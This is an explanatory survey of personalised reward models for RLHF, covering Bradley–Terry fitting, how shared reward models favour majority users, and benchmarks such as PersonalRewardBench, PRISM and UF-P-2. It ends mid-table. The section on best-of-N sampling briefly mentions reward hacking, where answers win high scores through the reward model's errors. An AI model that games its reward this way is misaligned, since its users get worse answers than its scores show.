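# Personalised reward models built on personas and synthesised user profiles, and how they hold up with little data and under distribution shift

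## Why one reward model for everyone fails some users

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. Developers train it on records of which answers people preferred, then use its scores to train a chatbot or to choose among the chatbot's draft answers. Most reward models give an answer the same score whoever the user is. A personalised reward model also takes in information about the user, so it can score the same answer differently for different users. This information may be a persona, which is a short text about the user written by the user or a language model, or a list of numbers learned from the user's past choices. Researchers build such models because people disagree about what makes an answer good, and the usual way of training a reward model cannot record who disagreed.

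Reward models are usually trained as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. Second, they show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit the reward model to many of these preference pairs. Collecting a pair takes much less effort than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model (the "policy") so that its answers score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Liu and colleagues take an example pair from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. A user asked who the South African president was, and one model replied "Jacob Zuma". The user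 preferred another model's longer answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking recent sources.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers nearly always use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the answers, and r(x, y) for the score. Then

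P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score has no meaning except next to another score for the same prompt.

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

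L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The standard reward model is a language model with a small linear layer attached, which converts the model's final internal state into a single number, the score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this design with code. The training loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected answer scores higher.

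Neither formula includes the user. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this the assumption of preference uniformity, meaning that the probability of preferring y₁ is the same for every user. They allow that the assumption may be reasonable for factuality and safety, where one wants what users have in common, but it is much less reasonable for style.

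### What the fit does to a minority

Suppose 100 users compare answers A and B to one prompt, and 70 choose A. Let d be the score of A minus the score of B. The average loss is

−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log(1 − σ(d)),

and its slope is σ(d) − 0.7. The minimum therefore lies where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Li and colleagues prove the general version: the fitted probability equals the vote share, so long as the reward function is flexible enough to fit each pair on its own. (A real network shares its parameters across prompts and will only come near this.)

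The model ranks A above B for everybody, so it is always right about the 70 users who prefer A and always wrong about the 30 who prefer B. Its average accuracy of 70% doesn't show this split. The fitted probability of 70% matches the overall vote exactly, but if users in each group always make the same choice, it is off by 0.3 for the majority and by 0.7 for the minority. Li and colleagues also show that the minority's error grows as the majority gets larger.

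Training a policy on these scores amplifies the majority's preference. Under the usual RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(d/β), where d is A's score minus B's and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 4,800. A policy that started out writing A and B equally often would end up writing B about once in 4,800 answers, even though 30% of users wanted it.

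Pooled data cannot show whether the 30 votes for B are noise. A 70% share for A could mean that every user picks A seven times in ten, or that 70% of users always pick A and 30% always pick B. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes the standard fit as assuming an answer, since it treats all variation between users as noise around one agreed ranking. A common adjustment gives each annotator a reliability parameter that multiplies the score gap. A positive multiplier can represent the 30 users as less reliable, but not as people who prefer B.

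When there are more answers and preferences differ in strength, users can be worse off even on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a family of models may fit every individual and still not fit the population's pooled choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that the single fitted model describes a "mythical user". They show that with more than two answers and no penalty on drift, RLHF follows the Borda rule and picks the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, which may not be the one that satisfies people most on average. Suppose 70% of users prefer A by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 30% prefer B by 0.9. People with a slight preference choose less consistently, so say the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second picks B practically always. A then wins 62% of comparisons and gets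 the higher score, although B would satisfy users more, by 0.13 on average.

How much this matters depends on how often people disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose their favourite of four answers to each of 20 everyday chatbot prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four to differ in values, for instance religious tradition against secular reason. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Because the researchers selected answers to bring out disagreement, the survey shows that people disagree on ordinary prompts, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would disagree about two answers a chatbot would normally produce.

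On some data, a single reward model serves most users fairly well. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, looked at five annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. At least one annotator dissented on 49% of the comparisons, yet the majority vote matched each annotator's own choices 81 to 87% of the time. This left little room for personalisation to help, and the personalised methods they tried gained little. In a second dataset, where reward models stood in for eight users, the majority vote matched one simulated user only 33% of the time, which is worse than chance, and a shared reward model failed that user. Dong and colleagues note that each person's consistency limits how accurate any model can be, since no model can predict choices that the same user would make differently another day.

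### A reward that depends on the user

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) listed as a fundamental problem that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and attributed this more to AI alignment in general than to RLHF. A personalised reward model replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y | user).

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, give a formal definition. Each user u has a hidden reward function R_u, which shows itself only through choices between two answers. Developers divide the user's preference pairs into context pairs, which they use to adapt the model, and target pairs, which they hold back for the test. The personalised model is then

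R̂_u = Adapt(context pairs of u; Ω),

where Ω stands for everything the users share, such as network weights or prompt templates. The measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of target pairs in which the model scores the user's preferred answer higher. Chance is 50%. The separation matters because a model that merely stored the context pairs would predict those perfectly and could be useless on anything else. In the example of A and B, a personalised model could be right about all 100 users, provided that their context pairs reveal which camp each belongs to.

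A reward model may not use the information it is given about a user. *PAFO* (2026) reports that a personalised reward model trained on everyone's data at once still tends to learn the majority's preferences, because most of the training pairs come from the majority.

The context pairs themselves are the larger problem, first because there are so few. Ryan and colleagues say there are usually 5 to 15 per user. PRISM's users had 5.7 conversations on average, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026).

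It is also unclear from a recorded choice why the user made it. The user who preferred the answer about Cyril Ramaphosa may have wanted the correct name, a full sentence, or the advice to check a recent source. The two answers differ in all three, so the recorded pair is the same whichever reason the user had. Ryan and colleagues call this problem preference attribution, and distinguish content (what an answer says) from presentation (its style, format and length). A model that wrongly attributes the choice to length will give this user long answers to every later question. One remedy is to ask users for their reasons. In the preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected after their survey, 44% of the annotations include an explanation in the annotator's own words. But asking takes up the user's time, and the usual record is still a click with no explanation.

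When there are only a few context pairs and the reasons for the user's choices are unknown, a model can easily overfit to accidents of those pairs. If 100 false explanations of a user's taste each have a 50% chance of matching any given choice, about three (100/32) will match all of the first five choices, and an average of 0.1 will match all of the first ten. So a profile can fit every choice a user has made so far and still be wrong, and with five pairs this is likely if the profile's writer considers enough hypotheses.

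### Ways to represent a user, and two kinds of scorer

Researchers have put the user into the model in several forms:

- a stated description, in which users say in their own words who they are or what they want;
- a synthesised profile, a persona that a language model writes from the user's past choices or conversations;
- demonstrations, meaning past choices that developers copy into the model's prompt as worked examples;
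- a user vector, a list of numbers that training derives from the user's choices and that the reward model takes as an extra input or uses to weight several shared reward functions;
- adapted weights, where developers fine-tune a copy of the reward model, or a part of it, on one user's pairs.

People can read and correct text descriptions of a user, and developers can reuse them with other models. A user vector is compact, but it has meaning only within the model that produced it.

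The scorer may be an LLM judge or a trained scalar model of the Bradley–Terry kind. *RightDiff* (2026) defines an LLM judge as an off-the-shelf language model that compares two answers directly, without any training for the task. A scalar model reads a prompt and one answer and, as *RRC* (2026) describes it, maps the final internal state to a number. Generative reward models fall between these two, because developers train them to write out a judgement before the verdict. A persona works with either a judge or a scalar model, since both read text. The judge can be a commercial model with closed weights. The scalar model needs thousands of training pairs, but it scores each answer separately, so ranking many at once takes little compute.

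Ryan and colleagues tested an LLM judge and a scalar reward model, both built on Llama 3.3 70B and given no information about the user. The judge's accuracy was 56.7% on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and 54.4% on pairs from PRISM. The scalar model scored 71.5% and 63.5%. The comparison favoured the scalar model, which had trained on other pairs from the same two sources. The researchers had also kept only test pairs on which a panel of LLM judges disagreed, which pushes any judge's accuracy towards 50%. Even so, the scalar model is a useful baseline for claims about personalisation, because a persona may raise a judge's accuracy by several points and still leave it well below that of a shared scalar model with no information about the user.

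### Best-of-N sampling

Developers can use a personalised reward to train a policy, as in RLHF, or apply it when the model answers. The simplest way to apply it at that stage is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy drafts N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score, y* = argmax r(x, y | user). One policy can serve everybody because only the choice among drafts depends on the user.

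Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so accuracy matters more directly here than in RLHF, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but in RLHF it can do worse than a less accurate one. No real reward model ranks everything correctly, and a search for the highest score will also find answers that score highly because of the model's mistakes. This is reward hacking, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to reduce.

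Best-of-N also cannot return an answer the policy never generates. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt in the ordinary way, the four included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

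## The benchmarks and the users in them

Researchers test personalised reward models on a small number of datasets, which differ so much that a good accuracy on one can be a poor one on another. On UF-P-2, a shared reward model does no better than chance, so an accuracy of 75% is a gain of 25 points. On Personalized RewardBench, one model scores nearly 76% in one subject area with no information about the user. The users differ too. Some are people who asked a chatbot their own questions, others are annotators who compared summaries of strangers' posts, and in the simulated datasets a "user" is a rule that a researcher wrote.

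### Chatbot Arena and PRISM

Much of the evidence on real users comes from two public datasets. One is Chatbot Arena, where visitors can ask whatever they like before they vote. The release that Ryan and colleagues used holds 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users. About 12,400 of them cast fewer than five votes, averaging fewer than two each. Many had come to try out the models, so some prompts are tests, such as a request to sort seven numbers.

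PRISM comes from a planned study of 1,396 participants from many parts of the world and focuses on values and controversial opinions. Participants scored model answers from 1 to 100. They also gave demographic details and wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model, so researchers can check a synthesised profile against the user's own account.

PRISM users score answers rather than choosing between two, so Ryan and colleagues had to convert the scores into pairwise preferences. They paired every answer with every other answer to the same message and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 10%. Four scored answers give up to six pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because a user who scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C. These pairs also share a topic. The median PRISM user in the finished benchmark has 22 pairs from only five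 conversations, while on Chatbot Arena every pair comes from a different conversation.

### PersonalRewardBench and its filters

PersonalRewardBench is what remained of the two datasets after Ryan and colleagues had applied three filters, one after another.

| Pairs left (users left) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| User has five or more pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
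| Query and answers are personalisable | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Five LLM judges do not all agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

(Elsewhere in the paper the PRISM count is 723.)

The benchmark requires at least five pairs per user because it uses some for context and some for the test. This minimum removes 92% of Chatbot Arena's users, the ones for whom a chatbot would have the least data. The benchmark therefore covers users with little data but not users with almost none.

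The researchers wrote guidelines that count a pair of answers as personalisable if two reasonable people could disagree about which is better. Answers to "Explain gravity to a 5-year-old" qualify, but answers to "What is 2+2?" do not, nor does any pair in which an answer is factually wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, applied the guidelines to the whole dataset. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 83% of a small hand-labelled sample, so it probably misclassified a fair number of pairs.

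Finally, five LLM judges compared the answers in every remaining pair, in both orders, and the researchers removed the pairs on which all five agreed. They did this to remove pairs where one answer is plainly nonsense, including those where the user had picked the nonsense by accident or on purpose.

This last filter is the one that pushes LLM judges' accuracy towards 50%. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, all five judges pick the response the user preferred on 45, all five pick the other response on 10, and they split on the remaining 45, where each judge is right half the time. Each judge's accuracy is 67.5% on all 100 pairs but 50% on the 45 that the filter keeps. A judge that scores in the mid-fifties on PersonalRewardBench may therefore do better on a chatbot's ordinary traffic.

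The effect should be strongest for the five models on the panel. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, was 56.7% accurate on the Chatbot Arena pairs without user information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that was not on the panel, scored 68.1%. It may be a better judge, but Ryan and colleagues point out that Google could have tuned it on the Arena data, which anyone can download. It scored only 56.5% on PRISM, about the same as GPT-4o-mini, which fits the tuning explanation better.

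The filter may also lower the best possible score. Judges disagree over matters of taste, which the benchmark is meant to test, but they also disagree when two answers are about equally good, and then the user's own vote may be close to random. The datasets don't record how often users would repeat their votes, so nobody knows whether the best possible score is 75% or 95%.

The researchers set aside half of the users for testing. They sorted each user's pairs by time, used the first 50% for learning and the next 20% for checking, and kept the last 30% as target pairs. A Chatbot Arena user with the median of seven pairs thus supplies three or four pairs to learn from, one to check against and two to predict.

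The Chatbot Arena test is small. It has 89 test users, and the published percentages are consistent with about 284 target pairs. At that size, the 95% confidence interval on a single accuracy is ±5 to 6 points, which matches what the paper reports for the trained scalar models. For LLM judges the paper reports about ±4 points, probably because it counts each pair twice, once in each order. The two judgements of a pair are not independent, so that interval is too narrow. PRISM has 378 test users and roughly 3,000 target pairs, which gives an interval below ±2 points, but this is also too narrow because PRISM's pairs overlap. A difference of two or three points between methods is weak evidence on Chatbot Arena and somewhat better evidence on PRISM.

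An improvement on PersonalRewardBench would also be smaller on unfiltered data. The benchmark contains 13% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 32% of the PRISM pairs from users with at least five pairs. Some of the missing pairs were probably dropped only because their user had too few others left. If a persona raised accuracy by 5 points on the benchmark's pairs and changed nothing on the rest, accuracy across all of these users' pairs would rise by about 0.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.6 on PRISM.

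### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a confusingly similar name but a quite different design. It starts from LaMP-QA, a dataset of users' questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with the user's earlier questions and a rubric, here a list of about five points that a good answer for this user should cover. Gemini 3 Flash, another Google model, wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one with the rubric and instructions to satisfy it, and the other with instructions to avoid it.

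The benchmark counts the answer that satisfies the rubric as the preferred one. No user chose between the two answers, so the label is reliable only if the rubric fairly describes what the user wanted. Each user also has only one test question, and there are no past choices for a model to learn from. A user's "profile" is the ten earlier questions that a search program finds most relevant to the current one.

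Ma and colleagues had annotators rate every answer from 1 to 5. In the averages below, the preferred answer's score comes first and the rejected answer's second.

| Domain | Personal rubric | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arts and entertainment | 4.84 / 1.46 | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 4.88 / 1.44 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 |
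| Society and culture | 4.93 / 1.49 | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 |

The gap on the personal rubric is very large, as the researchers intended. But the rejected answers also score 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on all three general measures in all three domains. Each average covers 767 to 1,074 answers, so chance cannot explain gaps of this size. The ratings therefore do not support the researchers' claim that the two answers are equal in general quality and differ only in how well they suit the user. The rejected answers are still good, with averages above 4. Annotators had the user's rubric in front of them and may have marked answers down on helpfulness for missing it. In that case, the helpfulness rating does not measure general quality, and the claim of equal quality loses part of its support.

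The reward models' scores also show that many of the pairs have an answer that looks better whoever is asking. Ma and colleagues left the user's profile out of their main test, on the grounds that ordinary reward models are not trained to read one. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. The researchers describe the 75.9% as a sign that reward models struggle with personalisation, but a model that never sees the user has no chance to personalise. If Gemini could settle some pairs on general grounds and had to guess the rest, it would need to settle about 52% of all pairs to reach that score.

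Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers, which might have helped it to tell them apart. This can't be the whole explanation, because InternLM2-7B, a much smaller open reward model, scored 75.0% on society without having written any of them. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to an overlap between personal rubrics and common sense. In their example, the rubric calls for advice on communicating with a supervisor. The preferred answer encourages a structured conversation, while the rejected one falls back on technical detail, and most readers with a problem at work would prefer the first. However, the scores don't exactly follow the difference in rated quality. The lifestyle questions have the smallest gap in helpfulness, yet Gemini scored highest on them.

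Some of the difference between the answers is stylistic, but style probably explains little of the models' success. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers only on the frequencies of words like "the" and "of", or on features such as sentence length and punctuation, and these classifiers picked the preferred answer 61 to 65% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but it is well above chance. Their better evidence is that the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points after another model reworded every answer.

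Gemini 3 Flash scored 98 to 99% when the researchers showed it the rubric. The labels therefore follow the rubrics consistently, as one would expect when the same model wrote the answers from those rubrics. A model that can apply a rubric may still be unable to infer it from ten old questions, and some of the gap between 76% and 98% may come from preferences that nobody could have guessed.

For these reasons, a personalised score on this benchmark is best compared with the same model's score without a profile, rather than with chance (50%). That baseline varies widely, from 48.5% for InternLM2-1.8B on arts to 75.9% for Gemini on lifestyle. The pairs are also easier to judge than those a chatbot would produce in use. Drafts for best-of-N sampling would typically each satisfy some of a user's wishes, and none would be written to avoid every one of them.

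### Users made from quality scores

In 2024 there was no large collection of preferences from people known to disagree, so Poddar, Wan and colleagues simulated one in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). They took UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model has scored chatbot answers on four qualities, and treated each quality as a user. Their UF-P-2 dataset has two users, one who always prefers the answer scored higher for helpfulness and one who always prefers the answer scored higher for honesty. UF-P-4 has four users, one for each quality.

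The researchers then removed the pairs on which all users agreed or had no preference. In UF-P-2 this leaves only pairs on which the two users make opposite choices, so a shared reward model, which ranks each pair the same way for both users, scores 50% by construction. Measured scores were 49.8% for a model built on GPT-2 and 47.2% for one built on Llama 2 7B. Variational Preference Learning (VPL), a method that turns a user's context pairs into a user vector, reached 74.8% and 76.4%, respectively.

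Pets, a smaller dataset from the same paper, shows how much it matters to remove the pairs that users agree on. Two simulated users rank four kinds of animal, and they agree on the best and the worst but disagree about the two in between. With the same users and method, a shared reward model was right on 95% of all the pairs but only 63% of the pairs where the users disagree.

UF-P-2 also makes it easy to work out who the user is. Its two users disagree on every pair, so a single context pair is enough to tell them apart if the model can recognise the more honest answer. The context pairs come from a short fixed list shared by all users, with 100 pairs for the GPT-2 model and 16 for the Llama model. The test also uses the same two users as training. The task is harder with four users, where VPL scored 61.5% against 53.5% for the shared model, a smaller advantage than with two.

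### The Reddit TL;DR annotators

The Reddit TL;DR dataset has few annotators and many choices from each, the reverse of PRISM. Annotators read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then picked the better one. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) dropped annotators with fewer than 50 choices, which left 40 annotators with about 3,750 pairs each. Because no chatbot user would supply that many, they gave the model only 100 or 150 pairs from each annotator it trained on and 50 from each unseen annotator, but kept the full test sets.

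Each annotator's accuracy is a precise estimate because it comes from nearly 1,900 test pairs. But 40 people is a small sample, and they all did one narrow task on texts they had not asked for. How a person likes someone else's post summarised is a limited guide to what they want from an answer about their own health or work.

Cai and colleagues also tested on PRISM but selected the data differently from PersonalRewardBench. They kept 1,287 users with at least six conversations and did not filter for personalisable queries or for disagreement among judges. Two papers that report "accuracy on PRISM" may therefore have used different pairs from different people.

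Their results include VPL, which allows a direct comparison of simulated and real users. On PRISM, VPL scored 64.3%, against 64.4% for a shared reward model they trained on the same data. On TL;DR, with 100 pairs per annotator, it scored 67.6% against 67.8%. Its gain of 25 points or more with the simulated users of UF-P-2 did not appear on either dataset. Real people agree about many pairs, and when they disagree, they seldom differ along a single dimension that one context pair would reveal.

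### Which users stand behind a claim of robustness

The last column of this table gives the accuracy of models with no information about the user, the baseline a personalised model has to beat.

| Test set | Users | What a model can learn each user from | Accuracy without user information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena | 131 real visitors | most of a median of 7 pairs | 68–71% (shared scalar model) |
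| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM | 723 real participants | most of a median of 22 pairs | 62–64% (shared scalar model) |
| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 users, with labels from rubrics | 10 past questions | 72–76% (best model) |
| UF-P-2 | 2 simulated | 2 to 8 pairs | 47–50% |
| UF-P-4 | 4 simulated | 2 to 8 pairs | 53% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 real annotators | 50 to 150 pairs | 68% |

Evidence that a method tolerates inconsistent users may come from simulated users. Poddar and colleagues reversed a share of the context labels at random and found that VPL still beat the shared model when a quarter of them were wrong. When half were wrong, the labels carried no information and the two models performed equally well. Random reversals are a mild error because they cancel out as the number of pairs grows. But a real user who clicks on the longer answer whenever they are in a hurry repeats the same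 error, and more pairs would only reinforce the wrong explanation of their choices.

Claims about unseen users are better supported. Cai and colleagues held out half of the users from training and repeated this with 20 random splits. Each split had about 640 unseen users for testing on PRISM, but only 20 on TL;DR.

The same paper reports accuracy for the worst-served users. On PRISM, the lowest-scoring tenth of users had an accuracy of about 38% under the paper's own method, and lower still under others. Scores below the 50% expected from guessing can arise by chance when each user has few test pairs. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user, and each user had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would show an accuracy of about 37%. With 25 pairs each, it would be about 48%, so the PRISM figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many test pairs each person had. Comparisons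 between methods on the same users are still informative. On TL;DR, chance has little effect on these scores, but the lowest-scoring tenth of its 40 annotators is only four people.

None of these tests measures whether a model adapts when a user's taste changes. PersonalRewardBench puts each user's earlier pairs in the context and the later ones in the test, but a PRISM user's pairs span only about five conversations. Ryan and colleagues note that a company would have hundreds of conversations with a regular user, but that academic researchers had no access to such data when the paper was written.

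## Conditioning on what users say about themselves

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to ask users about themselves and put their replies in an LLM judge's prompt. The judge then predicts which answer a user of that description would prefer. This works from a user's first question because it needs no past choices. The description may include demographics such as age and religion, a few sentences about the user's character, or a list of what the user wants from answers. PRISM's participants supplied all three. In most tests, each kind adds only a point or two to a judge's accuracy.

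### What each kind of statement adds

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the options on 15% of the PRISM data. They used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the judge and averaged each figure over five runs.

| Added to the judge's prompt | Example or content | Accuracy | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | | 62.42% | |
| Self-description | "I value honesty and integrity above all" | 63.22% | 0.80 |
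| Demographics | age, employment, education, religion, location | 63.34% | 0.92 |
| Weighted criteria | factuality 98, safety 29, creativity 9 | 63.63% | 1.21 |
| Inferred persona | written by the judge from past conversations | 64.02% | 1.60 |
| Style requirements | "The AI should be kind and respectful" | 64.24% | 1.82 |
| The last three together | | 66.17% | 3.75 |

The last three gains add up to 4.63 points, and the combination gains 3.75, so these kinds of information overlap only a little. The smaller gains are less certain. The paper gives no error bars for them, and averaging over five runs doesn't reduce the error from which pairs were sampled. If the sample had 10,000 pairs, and a change of prompt altered the verdict on 15% of them, the 95% interval on a gain would be about ±0.8 points, which is about the size of the gains from demographics and self-descriptions.

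Style requirements did best of the single additions, perhaps because they describe answers directly, so the judge doesn't have to infer from a trait such as honesty what the user wants from a chatbot. But nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be respectful and truthful, so some of the gain may come from giving the judge a general description of a good answer, which would help for any user. Giving the judge another user's requirements would settle this, but the comparison didn't include that condition.

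Ryan and colleagues tested demographics on PersonalRewardBench's PRISM pairs, which are harder because of the filters. (Without user information, o3 scores only 56.34% on them.)

| Judge | No user information | With demographics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.65% | 54.95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.80% | 54.06% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.35% | 53.89% |

Each figure has an interval of about ±1.24 points, so only the smallest model clearly gained. Some of its 3.3-point gain may be due to different wording, because the researchers took the demographic prompt from another paper. When Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama 3.1, demographics added 0.9 points at 8B and 0.2 at 70B. All of these judges score 55% or lower, compared with 62 to 64% for the shared scalar model.

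### An early result that looked better

The borrowed prompt comes from *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), which tested whether an LLM judge given a persona agrees with the person it describes. GPT-4 agreed with PRISM users 72.8% of the time. On OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions with each respondent's demographics, it agreed 63.5% of the time.

The persona contributes almost nothing to the PRISM figure. GPT-4 was right on 720 of 991 pairs (72.7%) with the full persona, and on 723 of 995 (also 72.7%) when Dong and colleagues cut the persona down to the user's religion. They attribute this to large differences in quality between the two answers, which make the preferred one obvious whoever the user is. PersonalRewardBench's filters remove many such pairs. With the same prompt, Llama 3 70B scored 72.2% in the 2024 test, and the later Llama 3.3 70B scored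 53.9% on PersonalRewardBench.

The persona matters more on OpinionQA because survey options don't differ in quality. Pooling the published counts gives the judge an accuracy of 63.4% with the full persona, 61.2% with education, location and ethnicity, and 58.8% with religion alone. Even with the full persona, the judge is wrong more than a third of the time. The researchers call this problem persona sparsity, meaning that the description is accurate but has little to do with the question. For example, knowing that somebody is a doctor is little help in guessing their favourite drink.

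Crowdworkers given the same information did about as well as GPT-4. The researchers showed them 300 of the OpinionQA cases, with three workers judging each case, and the majority verdict was right 63.3% of the time, against 62.3% for GPT-4. This suggests that the personas limit accuracy more than the judge does, though with 300 cases the uncertainty is over five points either way.

A judge model's certainty ratings can sometimes show when a persona is uninformative. Asked to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, GPT-4 reported high certainty on 480 of 3,015 OpinionQA cases and was right on 80% of those, compared with 60% of the others. When the persona included only religion, it reported high certainty on only ten cases. On PRISM, the number fell only from 120 to 92 and accuracy on these pairs stayed near 90%, so its certainty there mostly reflected how much better one answer was than the other.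 GPT-3.5's certainty ratings on OpinionQA did not indicate whether it was right.

### Why group membership predicts so little

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, asked how much demographics and similar variables could reveal in principle. They used ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness, and fitted a linear regression to each to predict people's ratings from their characteristics, with a separate baseline for each text. The characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings. By comparison, a regression on how Americans voted for president in 2012 explained 72% of the variance, although its inputs also included people's political attitudes.

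These percentages are easier to interpret with an example. Suppose there are two equal groups of users and two answers, A and B, and 60% of one group prefer A, compared with 40% of the other. Few demographic gaps in taste are that wide, yet group membership would explain only 4% of the variance (0.1² / 0.25), and a model that predicts from group alone would be right 60% of the time. For group membership to explain 72%, about 92% of one group and 8% of the other would have to prefer A.

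Knowing a user's group doesn't improve pairwise accuracy when both groups lean the same way. If 70% of one group and 55% of the other prefer A, the best guess is A for everybody, and accuracy is 62.5% whether or not the model knows the group. The groups really do differ, but the difference never changes which answer the model should pick. This is probably common on PRISM, where one answer is often better for most people.

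When Hu and Collier put the characteristics into the prompts of six language models, the gains were small and uneven. GPT-4, the most accurate model overall, explained less of the variance with personas than without on three of four datasets. Hu and Collier then tested models on election-survey questions whose answers personas predict to varying degrees. One of the best models captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real responses could explain. But where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the model often explained none, and nearly all of the text-rating datasets fall in that range.

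They suggest two reasons. People's identities are partly individual, so group-level variables leave much of a person out. Language models may also treat a group as if all its members thought alike. Training might fix the second problem, and Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*. They gave Llama 3 8B the kind of scoring layer that reward models use and fine-tuned it on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators. The model's input included each annotator's age, gender, race and education.

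On new texts rated by annotators from the training data, demographics improved the predictions, but an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more. For annotators the model had never seen, demographics added almost nothing. The gains had come mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, whom the model could identify individually. A reward model trained with demographics could likewise seem personalised if developers tested it only on users from its training data.

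Longer lists of attributes don't help either. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of up to nine attributes on five rating tasks, using five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Agreement with annotators, measured by a weighted kappa where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, usually peaked at one to three attributes and fell when the prompt included every attribute. On toxicity, for example, Mistral 7B's kappa rose from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation.

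The peak is partly a product of the method. Eight attributes can form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so the best score among the sets of three is more likely to be high by chance. The politeness results are more convincing because four of the five models did best without demographic prompts, even though chance favoured those prompts. Adding race cut Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

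### Can a model use a persona that fits?

A judge might also fail because it cannot apply even an informative persona. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this separately in *PersonaFeedback* by giving models a detailed persona and asking which of two answers suits it better. They expanded the profiles of 20 real people into 1,700 personas and used 200 of them in the benchmark. Nine annotators chose the answer that fitted the persona and was most helpful. The 8,298 cases include "specific" questions, which a language model wrote for a given persona, and "general" questions from a collection of real chatbot queries.

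The easy tier pairs the annotators' preferred answer with a generic or ill-fitting one. The medium and hard tiers pair answers of similar quality that differ slightly in how well they suit the persona. The researchers classed a pair as medium when annotators agreed strongly (a kappa above 0.6) and as hard when they agreed moderately (0.4 to 0.6), and dropped the rest. The table shows the accuracy of two OpenAI models and three scalar reward models, all given the persona.

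| Model | Specific, easy | Specific, medium | Specific, hard | General, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 83.2% |
| o3-mini | 91.8% | 77.5% | 68.6% | 82.4% |
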